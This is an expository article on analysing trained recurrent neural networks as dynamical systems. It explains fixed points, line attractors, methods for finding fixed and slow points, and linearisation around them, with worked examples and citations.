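# Fixed points and line attractors in trained recurrent neural networks

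## Recurrent networks as dynamical systems

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. The items can be words, sensor readings or pulses in a laboratory task. Only the hidden state passes between steps, so anything the network retains about earlier items must be in it. Training adjusts the weights, a large table of numbers, until the outputs are correct, but it gives no explanation of how those numbers produce them.

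A recurrent network applies the same update rule at every step, which makes it a dynamical system, meaning a set of variables together with the rules for how they change over time. A standard way to study an unfamiliar dynamical system is to look for the states where it does not change, then examine how it behaves near them.

### The update rule

In symbols,

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad y_t = C h_t + d.$$

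Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_t$ is the hidden state (a list of $N$ numbers, one per unit) and $F$ is the update function learned in training. The output $y_t$ is a linear readout, a weighted sum of the entries of $h_t$ plus a constant. In a network that judges film reviews, $x_t$ would be a vector representing the $t$-th word, and the readout after the last word would be a single number, positive for a favourable review. Since the readout can only compute a weighted sum, $F$ has to do the more complex computation.

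Recurrent networks differ in their choice of $F$. The vanilla RNN has the plainest one:

$$h_t = \phi(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b).$$

The matrix $W$ holds the weights from unit to unit, $U$ holds the weights from the input, and $b$ is a vector of constants. The function $\phi$ acts on each entry separately and is usually tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This update overwrites every unit at every step, so a stored value persists only if the weights reproduce it.

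Gated networks make survival easier. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes afresh at each step from the old state and the current input: $g_t = \sigma(W_g h_{t-1} + U_g x_t + b_g)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The update-gate RNN, or UGRNN, has just one. Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016), in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, built it by adding a single gate to a vanilla RNN:

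$$h_t = g_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - g_t) \odot \tilde{h}_t.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the candidate $\tilde{h}_t$ is the new state a vanilla RNN would have produced. A unit keeps its old value when its gate is 1, takes the candidate value when its gate is 0, and blends the two when its gate is in between.

The gated recurrent unit (GRU) blends old state and candidate in the same way, and has a second gate $r_t$ that masks parts of the old state while the network computes the candidate:

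$$\tilde{h}_t = \phi(W(r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + U x_t + b).$$

The long short-term memory network (LSTM) keeps a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, with one gate $f_t$ for how much of it to keep and another, $i_t$, for how much new material $\tilde{c}_t$ to write:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t.$$

A third gate, $o_t$, controls how much of the cell state appears in the hidden state, $h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$. For a dynamical analysis, the state of an LSTM is $h_t$ and $c_t$ concatenated, since $h_t$ alone does not determine the next step. When the entries of $f_t$ are close to 1, the cell state passes to the next step almost unchanged. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, therefore interpret gating as a learned control that keeps the dynamics stable without erasing information.

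### Holding the input still

In normal use, each new input changes the state, which makes it hard to separate the network's own dynamics from the effects of the input. Researchers therefore fix the input at one value $x^*$, very often zero. The update becomes $h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x^*)$, which depends only on the previous state. Such a system is called autonomous, and its starting state determines all its later states.

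As a recurrent network runs, its hidden state traces a path through state space, the space of all possible hidden states. *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics* (Vyas, Golub and colleagues, 2020) introduces the idea with a pendulum, whose state is two numbers, position and velocity. On a plot of one against the other, each swing traces a loop. Likewise, the hidden state of a network with 256 units is a point in a 256-dimensional space.

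Points in 256 dimensions can't be plotted directly, so most figures in this literature are projections made with principal components analysis. This method finds the direction along which a cloud of points varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. The figures plot the points by their first two or three coordinates along these directions, and the share of the total variance outside those coordinates measures how much the picture leaves out.

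A recurrent network with a constant input is an autonomous system, and a different constant input gives a different system. *Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language* (1995) analyzes a network with two hidden units that read strings of the letters a and b, and the analysis needed a separate map of arrows for each letter. The network's state can be pictured as a ball rolling on a hilly landscape, with a different landscape for each letter.

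With real text the input changes at every word, so treating it as constant is an idealisation. The idealisation should be a good one when informative inputs are rare, as with brief pulses separated by silence or reviews full of neutral words. Some tasks also have inputs that stay constant throughout a trial, such as a cue for which of two signals to add up. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, keep such cues at their actual values and set only the fluctuating inputs to zero.

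### Where the state can settle

A *fixed point* is a state that the update leaves unchanged:

$$h^* = F(h^*, x^*).$$

On the landscape, a fixed point is any place where the ball can rest. If the ball rests at the bottom of a valley, it rolls back after a nudge, and the fixed point is an *attractor*. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2021) defines an attractor more generally as the smallest set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow, so an attractor can be larger than one point. A network with several separate attractors can store which of several things happened, much as a light switch stays up or down after someone pushes it.

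A *repeller* is a fixed point that nearby states move away from in every direction, like a ball nudged off a hilltop. A *saddle* attracts states along some directions and repels them along others, like a mountain pass, where a ball pushed towards either peak rolls back but a ball pushed towards either valley keeps going. Sussillo and Barak, in *Opening the Black Box* (2013), single out saddles with only one unstable direction as especially useful for understanding a network. Such a saddle draws in states from a large region and sends them to one of two attractors, depending on which side they leave on.

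A *limit cycle* is a closed loop that attracts its surroundings. A pendulum clock has one, since after a knock the mechanism brings the swing back to its usual size. (A frictionless pendulum also goes round a loop, but a knock moves it to a different loop for good, so its loops attract nothing.)

A *slow point* is a state that moves too little to matter within the length of the task. For example, a state that drifts by one part in ten thousand per step moves about 2% in 200 steps, which is effectively zero for a network that reads 200 words. Many researchers, including Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, count slow points as fixed points.

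The most important structure for text classification is the *line attractor*, a curve made entirely of fixed points. The network's state near it behaves like a ball in a long, level gutter. A ball pushed up the side rolls back to the bottom, but a ball pushed along the gutter stays where it stops. Its position along the gutter can therefore store any number in a continuous range. In a neural network, the curve may bend, and it sits in a space with hundreds of other dimensions, along all of which the state falls back to the curve.

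An *attractor manifold* is a continuous set of states with one or more dimensions. The network returns to the set if pushed off it and stays where it lands if pushed along it. A ring-shaped manifold can store an angle, such as a compass heading, and a two-dimensional surface can store two numbers. Real networks need not have a perfect continuum. Khona and Fiete allow for a large number of separate attractor states so close together that they behave like a continuous set.

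### Testing for stability

Applying the nudge test to a network takes some linear algebra. Close to a fixed point, a small displacement $\delta$ becomes approximately $J\delta$ after one step, where $J$ is the recurrent Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives $J_{ij} = \partial F_i / \partial h_j$ at the fixed point. The eigenvalues of $J$ are the factors by which independent patterns of displacement, called eigenmodes, grow or shrink per step.

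In discrete time, which covers all the networks above, the fixed point is an attractor if every eigenvalue has magnitude below 1, a repeller if every magnitude is above 1, and a saddle if some are above and some below. An eigenvalue of magnitude exactly 1 corresponds to a marginally stable direction, along which a displacement neither shrinks nor grows. Each point on a line attractor has one such direction, which runs along the line.

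Neuroscientists often write their models in continuous time instead, as $dh/dt = G(h, x)$. The function $G$ gives the rate of change where $F$ gives the next state, so "no change" corresponds to 0 where it used to correspond to 1. The test changes to match: a direction is stable if the real part of its eigenvalue is below 0, unstable if it is above 0, and marginally stable at 0. Sussillo and Barak use a two-variable system that is small enough to check by hand:

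$$\dot{x}_1 = (1 - x_1^2)\,x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = x_1/2 - x_2.$$

Both rates are zero at $(0,0)$, $(1, \tfrac12)$ and $(-1, -\tfrac12)$. At the origin the eigenvalues have opposite signs, about 0.37 and −1.37, so it is a saddle. At each of the other two points both eigenvalues are −1, so those points are attractors.

(The two conventions cause real confusion. The same line attractor has an eigenvalue of 1 in a machine-learning paper and 0 in many neuroscience papers.)

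The linear test is not guaranteed to work for line attractors. It relies on the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which states that a nonlinear system near a fixed point behaves qualitatively like its linear approximation. The theorem covers only fixed points with no marginally stable direction, and every point on a line attractor has one. For example, the updates $h \to h - h^3$ and $h \to h + h^3$ both have a fixed point at 0 with an eigenvalue of exactly 1, but a state near 0 slowly returns to it under the first update and slowly moves away under the second. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) raises this gap as a potential problem but adds that it has not seemed to cause much trouble in practice.

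### A one-number integrator

The simplest recurrent network that can store a running total has a single unit and no nonlinearity:

$$h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + x_t.$$

When $\lambda = 1$ and the state starts at zero, the inputs +1, −1, +1, +1 bring it to 2, where it stays as long as the input is zero. Every number is a fixed point under zero input, so the line attractor is the whole number line, which is also the entire state space. The state depends only on the sum of the inputs, not their order.

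For other values of $\lambda$, the state after $T$ steps is $\sum_t \lambda^{T-t} x_t$, so an input that arrived $k$ steps ago has weight $\lambda^k$. With $\lambda = 0.99$, that weight is 0.37 after 100 steps and 0.13 after 200, so the integrator leaks and recent inputs outweigh old ones. Zero is now the only fixed point, and a steady input of 1 can never push the total past 100. With $\lambda = 1.01$, the weight instead grows to 2.7 after 100 steps and 7.3 after 200, so the earliest inputs dominate and the total grows without bound.

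A saturating nonlinearity stops the runaway growth, but the network still loses the stored total. If the update is $h_t = \tanh(1.01\,h_{t-1} + x_t)$, then without input the state ends up at one of two attractors, near 0.17 and −0.17, so it retains only the sign of the total.

A large network can do the same along one direction of its state space, where an eigenvalue near 1 plays the role of $\lambda$, while the eigenvalues in most other directions are much smaller. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) found that classifiers trained on reviews tally positive and negative words in roughly this way.

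Brains also need integrators. To hold the eyes still after a quick movement, the brainstem has to add up brief movement commands and hold the result. In *Monocular eye position specificity in the oculomotor neural integrator*, Okamura, Baker and Hirata (2011) describe that circuit in the same terms, as a perfect, leaky or unstable integrator, and report that altered visual feedback can make it leaky or unstable.

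### Where the approach came from

Neuroscientists described memories as attractors well before anyone could train large recurrent networks. In the Hopfield network, from the early 1980s, each stored pattern is a stable fixed point, and the network returns to the complete pattern when started from a damaged version of it. Models with a continuous set of stable states appeared around the same time. H. S. Seung's *How the brain keeps the eyes still* (1996) argued that the eye-position circuit forms an attractive line of fixed points, which requires precisely tuned positive feedback. In models like these, the theorist starts with a mechanism and picks weights that produce it.

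Early work on trained networks studied very small ones. The two-unit network of 1995 had to read some number of a's followed by the same number of b's and predict when the string would end. One trained version learned from strings with up to 11 of each letter and then handled up to 16. Each a multiplied the state's distance from an attractor by about 0.71, and each b multiplied its distance from a saddle by about 1.46. The product of the two factors is roughly 1, so the b's undid the a's one for one and the state crossed the readout's threshold on the last b. Another network of the same design, whose factors also nearly cancelled, reached 25, while two whose factors were far from inverses reached only 7 and 8. These are only a handful of networks, but the explanation is complete and accounts for both the successes and the failures. *Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn to Implement Symbol-Sensitive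 Counting* (Rodriguez and Wiles, 1997) extended the approach to a harder, palindrome-like language, where the network also had to copy and store its counts.

The whole state space of a two-unit network can be plotted on a page, but this is impossible for networks with hundreds or a thousand units, which most people treated as black boxes once trained. In 2013, Sussillo and Barak proposed searching these larger networks numerically for fixed and slow points near the paths that the networks follow while performing their tasks, then working out the linear dynamics around each point. They hypothesized that the points and the dynamics around them would reveal the mechanism. This could easily have been wrong, because some of the networks they studied had to produce continuous oscillations, whose paths were far from any fixed point. They conceded that it was not obvious in advance that finding the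 fixed points would help in those cases.

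## Finding fixed points and slow points

The simplest way to look for fixed points is to hold the input constant and let the network run. If the state comes to rest, it has reached an attractor. Sussillo and Barak add that running the dynamics backwards finds repellers, but that neither direction finds saddles. A state near a saddle escapes along the unstable directions when the dynamics run forwards and along the stable ones when they run backwards.

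In exact arithmetic, a state that starts exactly on a saddle's stable directions would converge to the saddle, but in a simulation, rounding errors push it away. The two-variable system from the last section has a saddle at the origin with an unstable eigenvalue of about 0.37, so a rounding error of $10^{-16}$ along the unstable direction grows to about 1 within 100 units of time. Saddles often determine which attractor a state ends up in, so a search that misses them leaves out much of the mechanism.

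### Minimising the speed

The 2013 method avoids the problem by turning the search into an optimisation over states. Let $v(h)$ be the change in state at $h$ with the input held at $x^*$. For a network that runs in steps, $v(h) = F(h, x^*) - h$, and for one in continuous time, $v(h) = G(h, x^*)$. The function to minimise is

$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v(h) \rVert^2.$$

The function $q$ is half the squared speed of the network state, like the kinetic energy of an object of unit mass. It is zero at fixed points and positive everywhere else. Saddles and attractors are both minima of $q$, because $q$ depends only on the state's speed, not its direction.

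The whole search goes as follows:

1. Run the trained network on its task and record the hidden states.
2. Pick some of those states at random as starting points.
3. Fix the input at one value.
4. From each starting point, adjust the state to make $q$ as small as possible.
5. Discard every result whose $q$ is above a chosen tolerance.
6. Merge results that are nearly identical.
7. Compute the Jacobian at each remaining point and classify the point by its eigenvalues.

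Minimizing $q$ changes only the state, not the weights, and the state generally takes a path that the network could not follow by itself.

Step 4 needs the slope of $q$. Let $A$ be the matrix of derivatives of $v$, with entries $A_{ij} = \partial v_i / \partial h_j$. For a network that runs in steps, $A = J - I$, so an eigenvalue of 1 for the recurrent Jacobian $J$ is an eigenvalue of 0 for $A$. The gradient and the matrix of second derivatives are

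$$\nabla q = A^\top v, \qquad \nabla^2 q = A^\top A + \sum_k v_k \nabla^2 v_k.$$

The Gauss–Newton approximation keeps $A^\top A$ and drops the sum. This avoids computing the network's second derivatives, and the error shrinks to zero as the state approaches a fixed point, because every $v_k$ does too. Sussillo and Barak passed $q$, its gradient and this matrix to a general-purpose optimiser in MATLAB.

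A Gauss–Newton step $\delta$ solves $A^\top A\,\delta = -A^\top v$. When $A$ is invertible, this reduces to $\delta = -A^{-1} v$, which is Newton's method for solving $v = 0$. The matrix $A^\top A$ has no negative eigenvalues, whatever the eigenvalues of $A$ are, so the search isn't driven away from a fixed point along its unstable directions.

### Finding a saddle by hand

The two-variable system was

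$$\dot{x}_1 = (1 - x_1^2)\,x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = x_1/2 - x_2.$$

The first rate is zero when $x_1 = \pm 1$ or $x_2 = 0$, and the second is zero when $x_2 = x_1/2$. Both hold only at $(0,0)$, $(1, \tfrac12)$ and $(-1, -\tfrac12)$. The matrix of derivatives is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -2x_1x_2 & 1 - x_1^2 \\ \tfrac12 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At the origin, the Jacobian has trace $-1$ and determinant $-\tfrac12$, so its eigenvalues solve $\lambda^2 + \lambda - \tfrac12 = 0$. They are $(-1 \pm \sqrt3)/2$, or about 0.37 and −1.37, as in the last section. At the two attractors, the top-right entry is zero and both diagonal entries are $-1$, so both eigenvalues are $-1$.

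If the system runs from $(0.3, 0.2)$, $x_1$ rises and the state ends up at the attractor $(1, \tfrac12)$. Minimising $q$ from the same point leads to the saddle instead. The velocity at the starting point is $(0.182, -0.05)$, and one Gauss–Newton step moves the state to about $(-0.107, -0.054)$. The second step moves it to $(0.0026, 0.0013)$, and the third brings it within $10^{-7}$ of the saddle. Sussillo and Barak started several minimisations from trajectories that pass near the saddle, and two of them ended on it.

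### Ghosts

Minimising $q$ can also end at a point that isn't fixed. The search stops wherever the gradient $A^\top v$ is zero, and Sussillo and Barak list three ways for this to happen:

- The velocity $v$ is zero. The state is a fixed point and $q$ is at its lowest possible value.
- The whole matrix $A$ is zero. The state may then be a local minimum of $q$, depending on the second derivatives. All $N^2$ entries of $A$ have to vanish at once, so this is a lot to ask of a large network.
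- The velocity is not zero, but $A^\top$ maps it to zero. This needs only one zero eigenvalue, with the velocity along the matching eigenvector. Sussillo and Barak expect it to account for most local minima in recurrent networks.

Their example of a local minimum that is not a fixed point is

$$\dot{x}_1 = x_2 - (x_1^2 + \tfrac14 + a), \qquad \dot{x}_2 = x_1 - x_2.$$

A fixed point satisfies $x_1 = x_2$ and $(x_1 - \tfrac12)^2 = -a$. When $a$ is negative there are two solutions, a saddle and an attractor. They merge at $a = 0$ and vanish when $a$ is positive. But $q$ still has a local minimum at $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12 + \tfrac{a}{2})$, where the velocity is $(-\tfrac{a}{2}, -\tfrac{a}{2})$. Sussillo and Barak call such a point a *ghost* of a fixed point.

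The matrix of derivatives at the ghost is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its trace is $-2$ and its determinant is 0, so its eigenvalues are 0 and $-2$. (The published article gives the second as $-\sqrt2$, which the trace and determinant rule out.) Nearby states fall quickly onto the diagonal direction $(1,1)$ and then drift slowly along it. For small $a$, a trajectory takes about $2\pi/\sqrt{a}$ units of time to pass the ghost, which is 63 units when $a = 0.01$ and 630 when $a = 0.0001$. When $a = 0.0001$, a state placed on the ghost drifts by only about 0.0035 in 50 units of time, so for a task of that length the ghost works as well as a real fixed point.

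If $A^\top v = 0$ and $v$ is not zero, then $A$ has an eigenvalue of 0, so $J$ has an eigenvalue of exactly 1. Every ghost therefore has a marginally stable eigenmode, and finding such a mode at a ghost is not by itself evidence of a line attractor. Better evidence would be many slow points along a curve, each with its marginal direction pointing along that curve.

### Choices that affect the answer

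To find fixed points, one first chooses a constant input. Sussillo and Barak used zero input for tasks with brief pulses because they wanted to know what the network did between pulses. For a network that received a constant signal setting the frequency of a sine wave, they kept the signal on, and the fixed points they found did not exist without it. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used zero input for their sentiment classifiers, though this is a little less natural for text, where no word has to correspond to the zero vector.

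The number of starting points varies widely. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) uses 10,000 hidden states that the classifiers visited on test reviews. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses six for each of two rhythms, namely the network's average state during that rhythm and five slightly perturbed copies. Searching from six nearby points can confirm a fixed point near the average state, but it can't survey the state space.

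Published tolerances on $q$ range from $7 \times 10^{-3}$, in *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts* (2023), down to the $10^{-30}$ that Sussillo and Barak set for two of their networks. A point's speed is $\sqrt{2q}$, so a point with $q = 10^{-4}$ moves at about 0.014 per unit of time, or about 0.4 over a trial of 30 units. With $q = 10^{-10}$, it moves about 0.0004 in the same time. At $q = 10^{-30}$, its speed is about $10^{-15}$, close to the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic.

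A very strict tolerance is not always better. One of Sussillo and Barak's networks stored two numbers on a plane of slow points. They needed a loose tolerance to cover the plane, but a strict one to keep the linear approximation at each point accurate. They settled on values just below $10^{-10}$, which gave them 2,000 slow points. A far stricter search on the same network found only two points, with $q$ around $10^{-21}$. They couldn't rule out that both were ghosts, but called them fixed points because the difference had no practical effect.

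Tolerances from different papers are hard to compare, partly because the papers define $q$ differently. Maheswaranathan and colleagues divide the squared change by the number of units $N$, while Sussillo and Barak divide it by 2. In a network with 256 units, the same cutoff allows a speed about 11 times higher under the first definition.

Merging duplicates requires a distance threshold, which is hard to choose for line attractors. Katz and Reggia, whose search method is described below, link any two points whose coordinates all differ by less than $2^{-21}$ (about $5 \times 10^{-7}$), then keep one point from each linked group. This is sensible for isolated fixed points, but on a line attractor a coarser threshold could link each point to its neighbour and reduce the whole line to one point. *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts* merges points within a distance of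 1, which is only safe if distinct fixed points are much further apart than that.

For an LSTM, $q$ has to include the change in both the hidden state $h$ and the cell state $c$. Suppose an entry of $c$ is 20 and rises by 1 at every step, with its output gate fully open. The corresponding entry of $h$ is $\tanh(20)$, which a computer rounds to 1, so it stays constant while the entry of $c$ keeps rising. A search that measured only $h$ would find a false fixed point. The search therefore has to run on $h$ and $c$ together, starting from pairs recorded at the same step. Entries of $c$ can also grow large while entries of $h$ stay between −1 and 1, so a single tolerance may mostly reflect the cell state.

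Software now handles most of this. Matthew Golub and David Sussillo released FixedPointFinder, a TensorFlow toolbox for the search, in 2018, and it now supports PyTorch as well. The user supplies the network, starting states and constant inputs, and the toolbox returns the points it finds with the linearised dynamics at each one.

canns, a Python library, has a version for networks written in JAX. By default it optimises all the starting states together for up to 5,000 iterations, with thresholds of $10^{-12}$ on $q$ and $10^{-20}$ on the change in $q$ per iteration. For each point, canns also stores the starting state, the input and the final $q$, so a researcher can apply a stricter tolerance later without repeating the search. The defaults still need thought. Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues (2026), in *JEDI*, fitted recurrent networks to brain activity and used a modified FixedPointFinder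 with a tolerance of $10^{-15}$ for one task and $10^{-9}$ for recordings from monkeys' motor cortex.

### Searches that guarantee more

Minimising $q$ does not guarantee finding every fixed point. *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers* (Katz and Reggia, 2016) describes a way to move from one fixed point to the next. For a chosen direction $c$, a directional fiber is the set of states whose velocity is parallel to $c$, so that $v(h) = \alpha c$ for some number $\alpha$. Every fixed point satisfies this equation with $\alpha = 0$, so it lies on every fiber. The fiber is defined by $N$ equations in $N + 1$ unknowns (the state and $\alpha$), so it is normally a curve. The algorithm follows the curve in small steps, corrects each step with Newton's method, and records a fixed point whenever $\alpha$ passes through zero.

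If the weight matrix is invertible and the curve is regular at the current point, their theorem gives a computable step size for which Newton's method converges to the same point a continuous walk along the curve would reach. So the walk never jumps to another part of the curve. But the fiber may have several separate pieces, and a walk along one piece never reaches the others.

In one network with only 64 units, the walk found 694 fixed points that a standard local solver missed, and the solver found 476 that the walk missed. Even the combined list may be incomplete.

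Networks built from ReLU units allow exact answers. A ReLU unit is linear on each side of zero, so once the sign of every unit is known, the update is an ordinary linear map. Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, study networks of the form

$$z_t = A z_{t-1} + W \max(z_{t-1}, 0) + b.$$

Here $A$ is a diagonal matrix of weights from each unit to itself. With $M$ units there are $2^M$ sign patterns, each defining a region of state space. In each region the only candidate for a fixed point is the solution of one linear system. The solution is a real fixed point if its signs match the signs that defined the region, and a *virtual* fixed point otherwise.

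Trying all $2^M$ regions is infeasible for large $M$, so their algorithm, SCYFI, starts in a random region and solves the linear system there. If the solution is virtual, it moves to the region containing that solution and tries again. For example, a single unit might have the update $z \to 0.5z - \max(z, 0) + 1$. If the algorithm starts in the negative region, the update is $0.5z + 1$, whose fixed point, 2, is positive and therefore virtual. The algorithm then moves to the positive region, where the update is $-0.5z + 1$. The fixed point there is $\tfrac23$, which is positive and therefore real.

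SCYFI solves for fixed points exactly, so it needs no tolerance for what counts as one. It finds cycles of $k$ steps the same way, by solving for a sequence of $k$ regions. In tests on small networks, the number of regions it had to search grew roughly linearly with cycle length, whereas the number in an exhaustive search grows exponentially. Eisenmann and colleagues show that the algorithm almost surely converges given enough random restarts, but their stronger results on its speed require extra assumptions about the weights. In practice, then, a user still has to decide when to stop searching.

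Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, show how to provably find every fixed point of a piecewise-linear network whose weight matrix has low rank $R$. The low rank confines the dynamics to $R$ dimensions, and each ReLU unit divides that space with one flat boundary. With $N = 100$ units and $R = 2$, the boundaries create at most 5,051 regions, compared with $2^{100}$ sign patterns in general. The method solves one small linear system per region. When they limited an approximate search to the same number of matrix inversions, it usually missed some of a network's 17 fixed points.

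These exact methods have trouble with line attractors, the structure that matters most for text classification. The linear system for a region has a unique solution only if the region's Jacobian has no eigenvalue of 1. On a perfect line attractor the Jacobian does have an eigenvalue of 1, and the region contains either a continuum of fixed points or none, an exception that Eisenmann and colleagues note. In a trained network, the eigenvalue is usually close to 1 but not exactly 1. The exact method then reports at most one fixed point in the region and omits the slow points that make up the approximate line attractor.

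Tamura and Tanaka (2026), in *From Redundancy to Minimality*, use exact fixed points to simplify networks in which some units are ReLUs and the rest are linear. Each linear region holds at most one isolated fixed point, so a network that reproduces $Q$ of them needs at least $Q$ regions, and therefore at least $\log_2 Q$ ReLU units, rounded up. Tamura and Tanaka first train a network with ten ReLU units, then replace the ReLUs with linear units one at a time. Each replacement merges neighbouring regions, and they reject any that would put two fixed points in the same region. Finally, they retrain the smaller network with the original as its teacher.

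They tested this on chaotic systems with known fixed points, using 30 random seeds for each setting. For a system with five fixed points, training a small network directly reached the minimal form about 23% of the time, and their procedure reached it 82% of the time. With seven fixed points the rates were 3% and 49%, and with nine they were 3% and 8%. On another system with five fixed points, the procedure reached the minimal form 15% of the time but recovered only 22% of the fixed points in the right positions. The larger networks it started from had already misplaced some of them, and reduction can't correct their positions. The lower bound also assumes isolated fixed points, so it doesn't apply to line attractors.

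### What the search can miss

For most trained networks, including LSTMs and GRUs, minimising $q$ is still the practical option, though a network may have far more fixed points than any search can list. *Complexity and dynamics of partially symmetric random neural networks* (2025) calculates the explosive growth of this number in networks with random weights. It grows faster when the two weights joining a pair of units tend to have opposite signs, and slower when they tend to have the same sign. Networks trained on simple tasks seem to have far fewer fixed points. Sussillo and Barak started from 600 states of a 1,000-unit memory network and found 26 distinct fixed points. When many starts lead to the same few points, it is reasonable to think that few others lie near the states the network uses, but this is evidence only about the regions where the search began.

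Researchers start the search from visited states because a fixed point in a remote part of state space may have no effect on the task. The minimisation can still end far from where the network operates. Stubenrauch, Keup and colleagues (2023), in *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks*, calculated that the fixed points and the activity of chaotic networks with random weights occupy separate shells of state space, so a search there would start in one shell and finish in the other. Distant fixed points can still be relevant. In the sine-wave network, the fixed points were in the middle of the loops, far from the states the network visited, but they still predicted the frequencies. To find out whether a fixed point matters, a researcher has to test it against the network's behaviour.

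Searches for fixed and slow points miss limit cycles, because a state on a cycle never slows to a stop. A search started on a cycle moves off it towards some other point, often an unstable fixed point inside the loop. SCYFI can find cycles in ReLU networks. In a model that Eisenmann and colleagues trained on recordings from a rodent neuron, a stable cycle of 39 steps corresponded to the neuron's spiking, and a search for fixed points alone would have missed it. For other discrete-time networks, one can minimise $\lVert F^k(h) - h \rVert^2$, where $F^k$ is the update applied $k$ times. This works only when the period is a whole number of steps, and one has to guess $k$ first. Some networks also solve their tasks without using fixed points, and for them a search can return accurate points that don't explain how the network solves its task.

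## Linearising around a fixed point

The stability test uses only the eigenvalues of the recurrent Jacobian, which determine whether a small perturbation to the state dies out. In a network, these perturbations come from inputs, so explaining a computation also requires knowing how an input moves the state, how much of that movement persists, and where in state space the state ends up. A linear approximation at the fixed point gives all three.

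### The first-order expansion

Let $h^*$ be a fixed point under the constant input $x^*$, and let $\Delta h_t = h_t - h^*$ and $\Delta x_t = x_t - x^*$ be the distances from them. A Taylor expansion of the update gives

$$h_t = F(h^*, x^*) + J_{\text{rec}}\,\Delta h_{t-1} + J_{\text{inp}}\,\Delta x_t + \text{(quadratic and higher terms)}.$$

Here $J_{\text{rec}}$ is the recurrent Jacobian from the stability test, and the input Jacobian $J_{\text{inp}}$ has entries $\partial F_i/\partial x_j$, also taken at the fixed point. Since $F(h^*, x^*) = h^*$, subtracting $h^*$ from both sides removes the constant. With $x^* = 0$ and the higher terms dropped,

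$$\Delta h_t \approx J_{\text{rec}}\,\Delta h_{t-1} + J_{\text{inp}}\,x_t.$$

Maheswaranathan and colleagues also tried the average word vector as $x^*$ for their sentiment classifiers. This made no difference, which is unsurprising because the average was within 0.008 of zero.

For a vanilla RNN, differentiating $\phi(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)$ gives the Jacobians $J_{\text{rec}} = DW$ and $J_{\text{inp}} = DU$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of gains, the slopes of $\phi$ at each unit's net input. For tanh, the gain of unit $i$ at a fixed point is $1 - (h_i^*)^2$, so a unit at 0 has a gain of 1 and a unit at 0.99 has a gain of about 0.02. Because the gains differ between fixed points, one network can act as a different linear system near each of them, even though its weights don't change.

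In the UGRNN, the derivative of the gate appears multiplied by $h^* - \tilde{h}^*$, the difference between the old state and the candidate. At an exact fixed point the two are equal, so this term vanishes and

$$J_{\text{rec}} = \operatorname{diag}(g) + \operatorname{diag}(1-g)\,DW.$$

If every gate equals 0.99 and $DW$ has an eigenvalue of 0.5, the matching eigenvalue of $J_{\text{rec}}$ is $0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.995$. A vanilla RNN would need weights that produce 0.995 directly. The GRU's Jacobian has the same form, with the reset gate inside the derivative of the candidate. In practice, software computes these matrices by automatic differentiation.

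### How far the approximation reaches

Sussillo and Barak state two conditions for linearising around a chosen point. For a displacement $\delta$ from that point, the linear term $A\delta$, where $A$ is the matrix of derivatives of the velocity $v$, has to be larger than both the velocity at the point and the quadratic term of the expansion.

With one variable the conditions are easy to solve. If $v = c + a\delta + b\delta^2$, the linear term dominates when

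$$|c/a| < |\delta| < |a/b|.$$

With $c = 0.0001$, $a = -0.1$ and $b = 0.5$, the valid range of displacements is 0.001 to 0.2. At a true fixed point, $c$ is zero and there is no lower limit. At faster points the lower limit is higher, and when $c$ reaches 0.02 the two limits meet and no valid range remains. In many dimensions, the valid region around a slow point is a kind of shell.

The conditions fail for displacements along a line attractor because $A\delta$ is zero or nearly zero there, so one has to measure any drift along the line separately.

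At a slow point, the linearised equation also has a small constant term, $F(h^*, x^*) - h^*$, which acts like a weak steady input. Sussillo and Barak found it negligible in practice. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) argues that linear approximations are valid around fixed points but not around slow points. This is fair if "valid" means that a theorem guarantees the right qualitative picture. One can test whether the approximation is accurate enough over 50 steps by running the linearised and full systems and comparing them.

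Sussillo and Barak made one such check on their sine-wave network, whose states stay far from any fixed point. The linear term was at least twice as large as the quadratic one along all 51 trajectories, which is a modest margin.

### What happens to one input

Suppose the network starts at the fixed point, so $\Delta h_0 = 0$. Writing $J$ for $J_{\text{rec}}$, the first two steps give

$$\Delta h_1 = J_{\text{inp}} x_1, \qquad \Delta h_2 = J J_{\text{inp}} x_1 + J_{\text{inp}} x_2,$$

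and after $T$ steps

$$\Delta h_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} J^{\,T-t} J_{\text{inp}}\, x_t.$$

In a linear approximation around a single fixed point, each input adds its own term to the network's state regardless of the other inputs, so the word "not" can't reverse the effect of the word after it.

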